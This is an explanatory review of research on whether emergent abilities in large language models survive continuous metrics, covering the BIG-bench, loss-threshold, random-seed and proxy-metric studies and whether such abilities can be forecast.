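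Even the softer version mainly explains jumps after they have been observed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said.

The experiments also left out PaLM, the model family in which most of the hand-annotated tasks first emerged. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this gap and accept that some abilities might appear abruptly, for example if the power law itself has a break. They claim that some of the abilities previously called emergent appear to be mirages produced by how researchers analysed them, and they write that this should not be read as a claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

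## Whether jumps survive other metrics and can be predicted

Scoring the same tasks with different metrics is one way to find out how many jumps are mirages. If a jump remains under a metric that gives credit for small improvements, all-or-nothing scoring can't be its only cause. If the curve becomes smooth, the ability didn't appear sharply, but that doesn't show that anyone could have used the smooth curve to forecast the original score.

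### Early checks on BIG-bench

In 2022, before the metric explanation became well known, Wei and colleagues tested whether jumps survive other metrics. They plotted performance on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers (modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and periodic elements) under every metric BIG-bench provided. These included BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, and BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar two texts are. Performance on all three tasks jumped under every metric.

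This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the metrics is a continuous metric based on the model's probabilities. For arithmetic, most of them also give hardly any partial credit. BLEU and ROUGE compare whole words, and the answer is a single number, so 376 gets no credit when the correct answer is 378. Transliteration is the best test of the three because its answers are several words long. A model could therefore earn partial credit, but the smaller models earned almost none.

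Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss, a continuous metric, on six tasks that were emergent for LaMDA. On all six, the loss improved while the scores were still near random. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the scale where the score began to rise sharply. Wei later described the loss on modified arithmetic as only slightly smoother than the score, and the loss on transliteration as having a large kink that would be hard to predict. On these tasks, exact match seems to exaggerate a real change in the rate of improvement.

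The other three tasks were multiple choice, and for these Wei and colleagues tracked the right and wrong options separately. The average loss fell for both, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy rose substantially. A model's choice depends on how the right option compares with the wrong ones, so a smooth fall in loss on the right option may not mean that the model is getting better at choosing.

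### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models through training instead of comparing only finished ones. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text. The three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

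Scores improved from the beginning on eight datasets, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also calculated the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both showed the same threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

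The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but it also falls when a model that knows nothing becomes less confident. Du and colleagues add up the squared gaps for all four options, so their scores run higher than those in the earlier two-option examples. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives the same probabilities, and each option is correct equally often:

| Probabilities for options A, B, C and D | Average Brier score |
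|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |

In all of these rows, the model's answers are unrelated to the questions, so only a score below 0.75 shows that a model's answers depend on them. But a model whose answers do depend on the questions can still score 0.75 or higher. For example, a model that is always completely certain and is right half the time scores 1.0, which is worse than uniform guessing, even though it is twice as accurate.

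Du and colleagues use this baseline to reinterpret the LaMDA result, in which jumps on BIG-bench disappeared under the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks plotted. If so, the smooth curves may mostly show models becoming less overconfident. But the calculation relies on their guess that the plotted scores had been divided by the number of options, which they infer because one value would otherwise be too low. The smaller models may also have had some skill, since a model that has some skill can still score worse than guessing if it is overconfident.

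They raise a similar objection to a 2023 study by Xia and colleagues, which found smooth improvement on almost all BIG-bench tasks. That study measured perplexity, a transformed version of cross-entropy loss, on the correct options. But perplexity on the wrong options was also falling, and the two diverged only near the end of training.

Only these two reinterpretations in Du's paper concern BIG-bench. The 12 datasets in the new experiments come from elsewhere. The threshold at a pre-training loss of 2.2 therefore counts against the general claim that continuous metrics remove emergence, but it doesn't show how many of the 67 hand-labelled tasks would keep their jumps. The 2.2 figure is also specific to these models, since pre-training loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

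Du and colleagues also found a bend rather than a jump. They define an emergent ability as one whose score stays at chance while the loss is above a threshold and improves as the loss falls below it. On their four datasets, the improvement past the threshold was gradual. A developer who tested a model often enough during training would see it do slightly better than chance before it did much better. This is very different from a phase transition, in which a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. Simple extrapolation still fails, because nothing in the flat part of the accuracy curve shows where the climb will begin.

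### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can hide large changes, such as the opposite trends that Wu and Lo found on easy and hard questions. Du and colleagues report averages over whole tests, so the flat stretch in their results could also hide opposite trends.

Five of Wu and Lo's six tasks come from BIG-bench, which makes their results more relevant to the 92% figure. They use a continuous metric, a variant of the Brier score that treats all wrong options as one, so the score doesn't change when probability moves from one wrong option to another. Under this metric, the jump on BIG-bench's Persian question answering task became a smooth improvement, but performance on its arithmetic task still rose sharply.

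Wei's and Wu and Lo's checks together cover 12 different BIG-bench tasks. Two of these, periodic elements and arithmetic, aren't on the hand-annotated list, so the checks cover at most ten of the list's 67 tasks. They show that some jumps survive some changes of metric, but they cover far too few tasks to estimate what share of the jumps on the list would survive.

Wu and Lo also used the opposite trends to make forecasts. They divided each task's questions into three groups by difficulty and fitted one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, using only models below the threshold. They averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while fitting a standard S-shaped curve to accuracy did not.

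Wu and Lo's forecast wasn't blind, though. They located the threshold by looking at where accuracy rose, and they chose the shapes of the fitted curves after seeing the pattern they wanted to extend. A developer with only the small models wouldn't know where the threshold was.

### Luck between training runs

Scaling curves usually include only one training run at each model size. The result of a run depends partly on chance, because the random seed determines the model's starting values and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the training many times to see how much this matters.

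In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. A curve plotted from one run per size jumps when one model falls in the low cluster and the next larger model falls in the high one, but with other seeds the curve can rise steadily. As models grew, the most common result changed abruptly, while the share of successful runs mostly increased gradually.

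The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They therefore argue that the jumps are real for individual models, since each model either has learned the skill or hasn't. The probability that a model learns the skill changes gradually with its size.

They found two clusters on MMLU as well, though in a more artificial setting. Training a large model from scratch dozens of times would cost too much, so they took a model with half a billion parameters, randomised its final layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With these questions at 10% of the data, some models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The two clusters also appeared in the models' loss. But much of the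 gap between the clusters reflects whether a model gives a valid answer at all, even a guess, and learning to do that is a modest kind of emergent ability.

Zhao and colleagues didn't retrain models on any BIG-bench task, so their experiments don't show how many of the benchmark's jumps depended on a lucky or unlucky run. They write that 8% of BIG-bench tasks with large breakthroughs remain emergent according to Schaeffer's 2023 paper, but this misreads the 92% figure. The other 8% are abilities that appeared under two other metrics. The count doesn't show whether they, or any of the 92%, would remain emergent if the metric changed.

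### What a useful forecast would need

In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo predicted how the curves of existing models would change shape under another metric. They didn't use small models to forecast the score of a larger, untested one. Foreseeing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would require at least such a forecast, so the paper didn't test the claim in Stanford's publicity that general AI would be foreseeable.

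Wei argues that people want exact answers on many tasks, so a continuous metric matters mainly if it helps predict when models will produce them. When he wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that such a metric could do this. He suggests using small models to predict a large model's loss and then converting that loss into accuracy, which is the difficult step. According to Wei, developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with about a thousandth of its computation, but could not predict other behaviours even from models trained with half of its computation.

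A continuous metric can be useful without passing this test. The loss on the six LaMDA tasks showed that small models were changing while their accuracy stayed flat, and Wei accepts this. Such a change gives developers a reason not to treat a flat score as proof that larger models will fail too. However, it doesn't show at what scale accuracy will rise, and accuracy may not rise at all if only the model's confidence is improving.

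### Predicting BIG-bench scores

Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network on BIG-bench's experiment records to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Its predictions explained 94% of the variation in scores (an R-squared of 0.94) on the tasks Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, and 95% on the others.

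In these results, which come from splitting the records at random, emergent abilities look almost as predictable as any others. However, the network might have been trained on a model's scores on a task with one and three worked examples before predicting the same model's score with two. This tests interpolation, or filling gaps between known results, while forecasting a larger model's performance requires going beyond them.

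Modified arithmetic is one of the best-known emergent tasks, yet it was among the five that the network predicted best. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network had learned about the jump from results for other models or other numbers of examples. The network could therefore predict the jump only after someone had observed it.

In a harder test, the researchers hid all of a model family's results on a group of tasks. R-squared fell to 0.86 overall, and in several cases the network predicted emergent abilities that didn't appear. Its training data still included other families' results on the hidden tasks and the hidden family's results on other tasks. Such predictions could let a developer skip some tests on a new model, but they are little help with an ability that no model has yet shown.

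The small gap between 0.94 and 0.95 is also hard to interpret, because R-squared depends on how much the scores vary, which differs between groups of tasks. Some tasks are far easier than others, so a predictor can explain much of the variation by learning each task's usual score, without predicting any jump.

### Why wrong options spoil the forecast

In their 2024 paper on predicting accuracy, Schaeffer and colleagues, who again included Miranda and Koyejo, looked for the point where predictability is lost. They used five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, none of them from BIG-bench. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked the amount of computation used to train it, and repeated this at each stage of calculating accuracy:

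1. Take the log-probability the model gives to the text of the correct option.
2. Convert it into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the available options.
4. Give a score of 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scores for about 90% of the questions had a correlation with computation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage did not change the rank correlations. After the third, only 40% of questions were above 0.75. The fourth stage, which applies the all-or-nothing rule, reduced the correlations further, but much of the predictability had already been lost by then.

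The third stage has this effect because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct text a probability of 0.03 and the only wrong option 0.02, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.08. The larger model is better at predicting the correct text, but that option's share of the two probabilities falls from 60% to 33%, so the model chooses the wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options generally rise together with scale. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

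The Brier score doesn't make performance easier to predict, because it uses the shares from the third stage. This differs significantly from the 2023 paper, which presented continuous metrics as giving smooth and predictable curves. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting accuracy by extrapolating the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they leave open whether this would work.

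### Forecasts from proxy metrics

More recent work looks for measurements in small or partly trained models that forecast exact scores. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's worked solution and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the previous ones. Patel and colleagues combine ten measurements, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics.

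They first used these metrics to rank 18 existing models on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. They chose the combination of metrics using four tests and then tried it on two others. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' real rankings, compared with 0.36 for cross-entropy loss on general web text. This is good evidence that a continuous measurement on relevant text can provide information about exact scores. But these models could already do some of the work, so the result doesn't show that the metrics can predict when an ability will first appear.

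Patel and colleagues' forecasts during training come closer to what Wei asked for. Using the early stages of a training run, they predicted accuracy after up to 18 times as much computation, with roughly half the error of existing methods. According to Wei and colleagues' figures, the largest PaLM model used about nine times as much computation as the next largest PaLM model, and the largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times as much as the next largest GPT-3 model. A method that worked over a factor of 18 could in principle have covered the gaps in which many of the BIG-bench jumps occurred. But forecasting later stages of one training run may be easier than forecasting a larger model, and the error could still be large if the existing methods were poor.

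Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of scaling laws for specific tasks extrapolate reliably. Proxy metrics also need a worked solution to a known task, so they can help forecast only those abilities that somebody has thought to test for.
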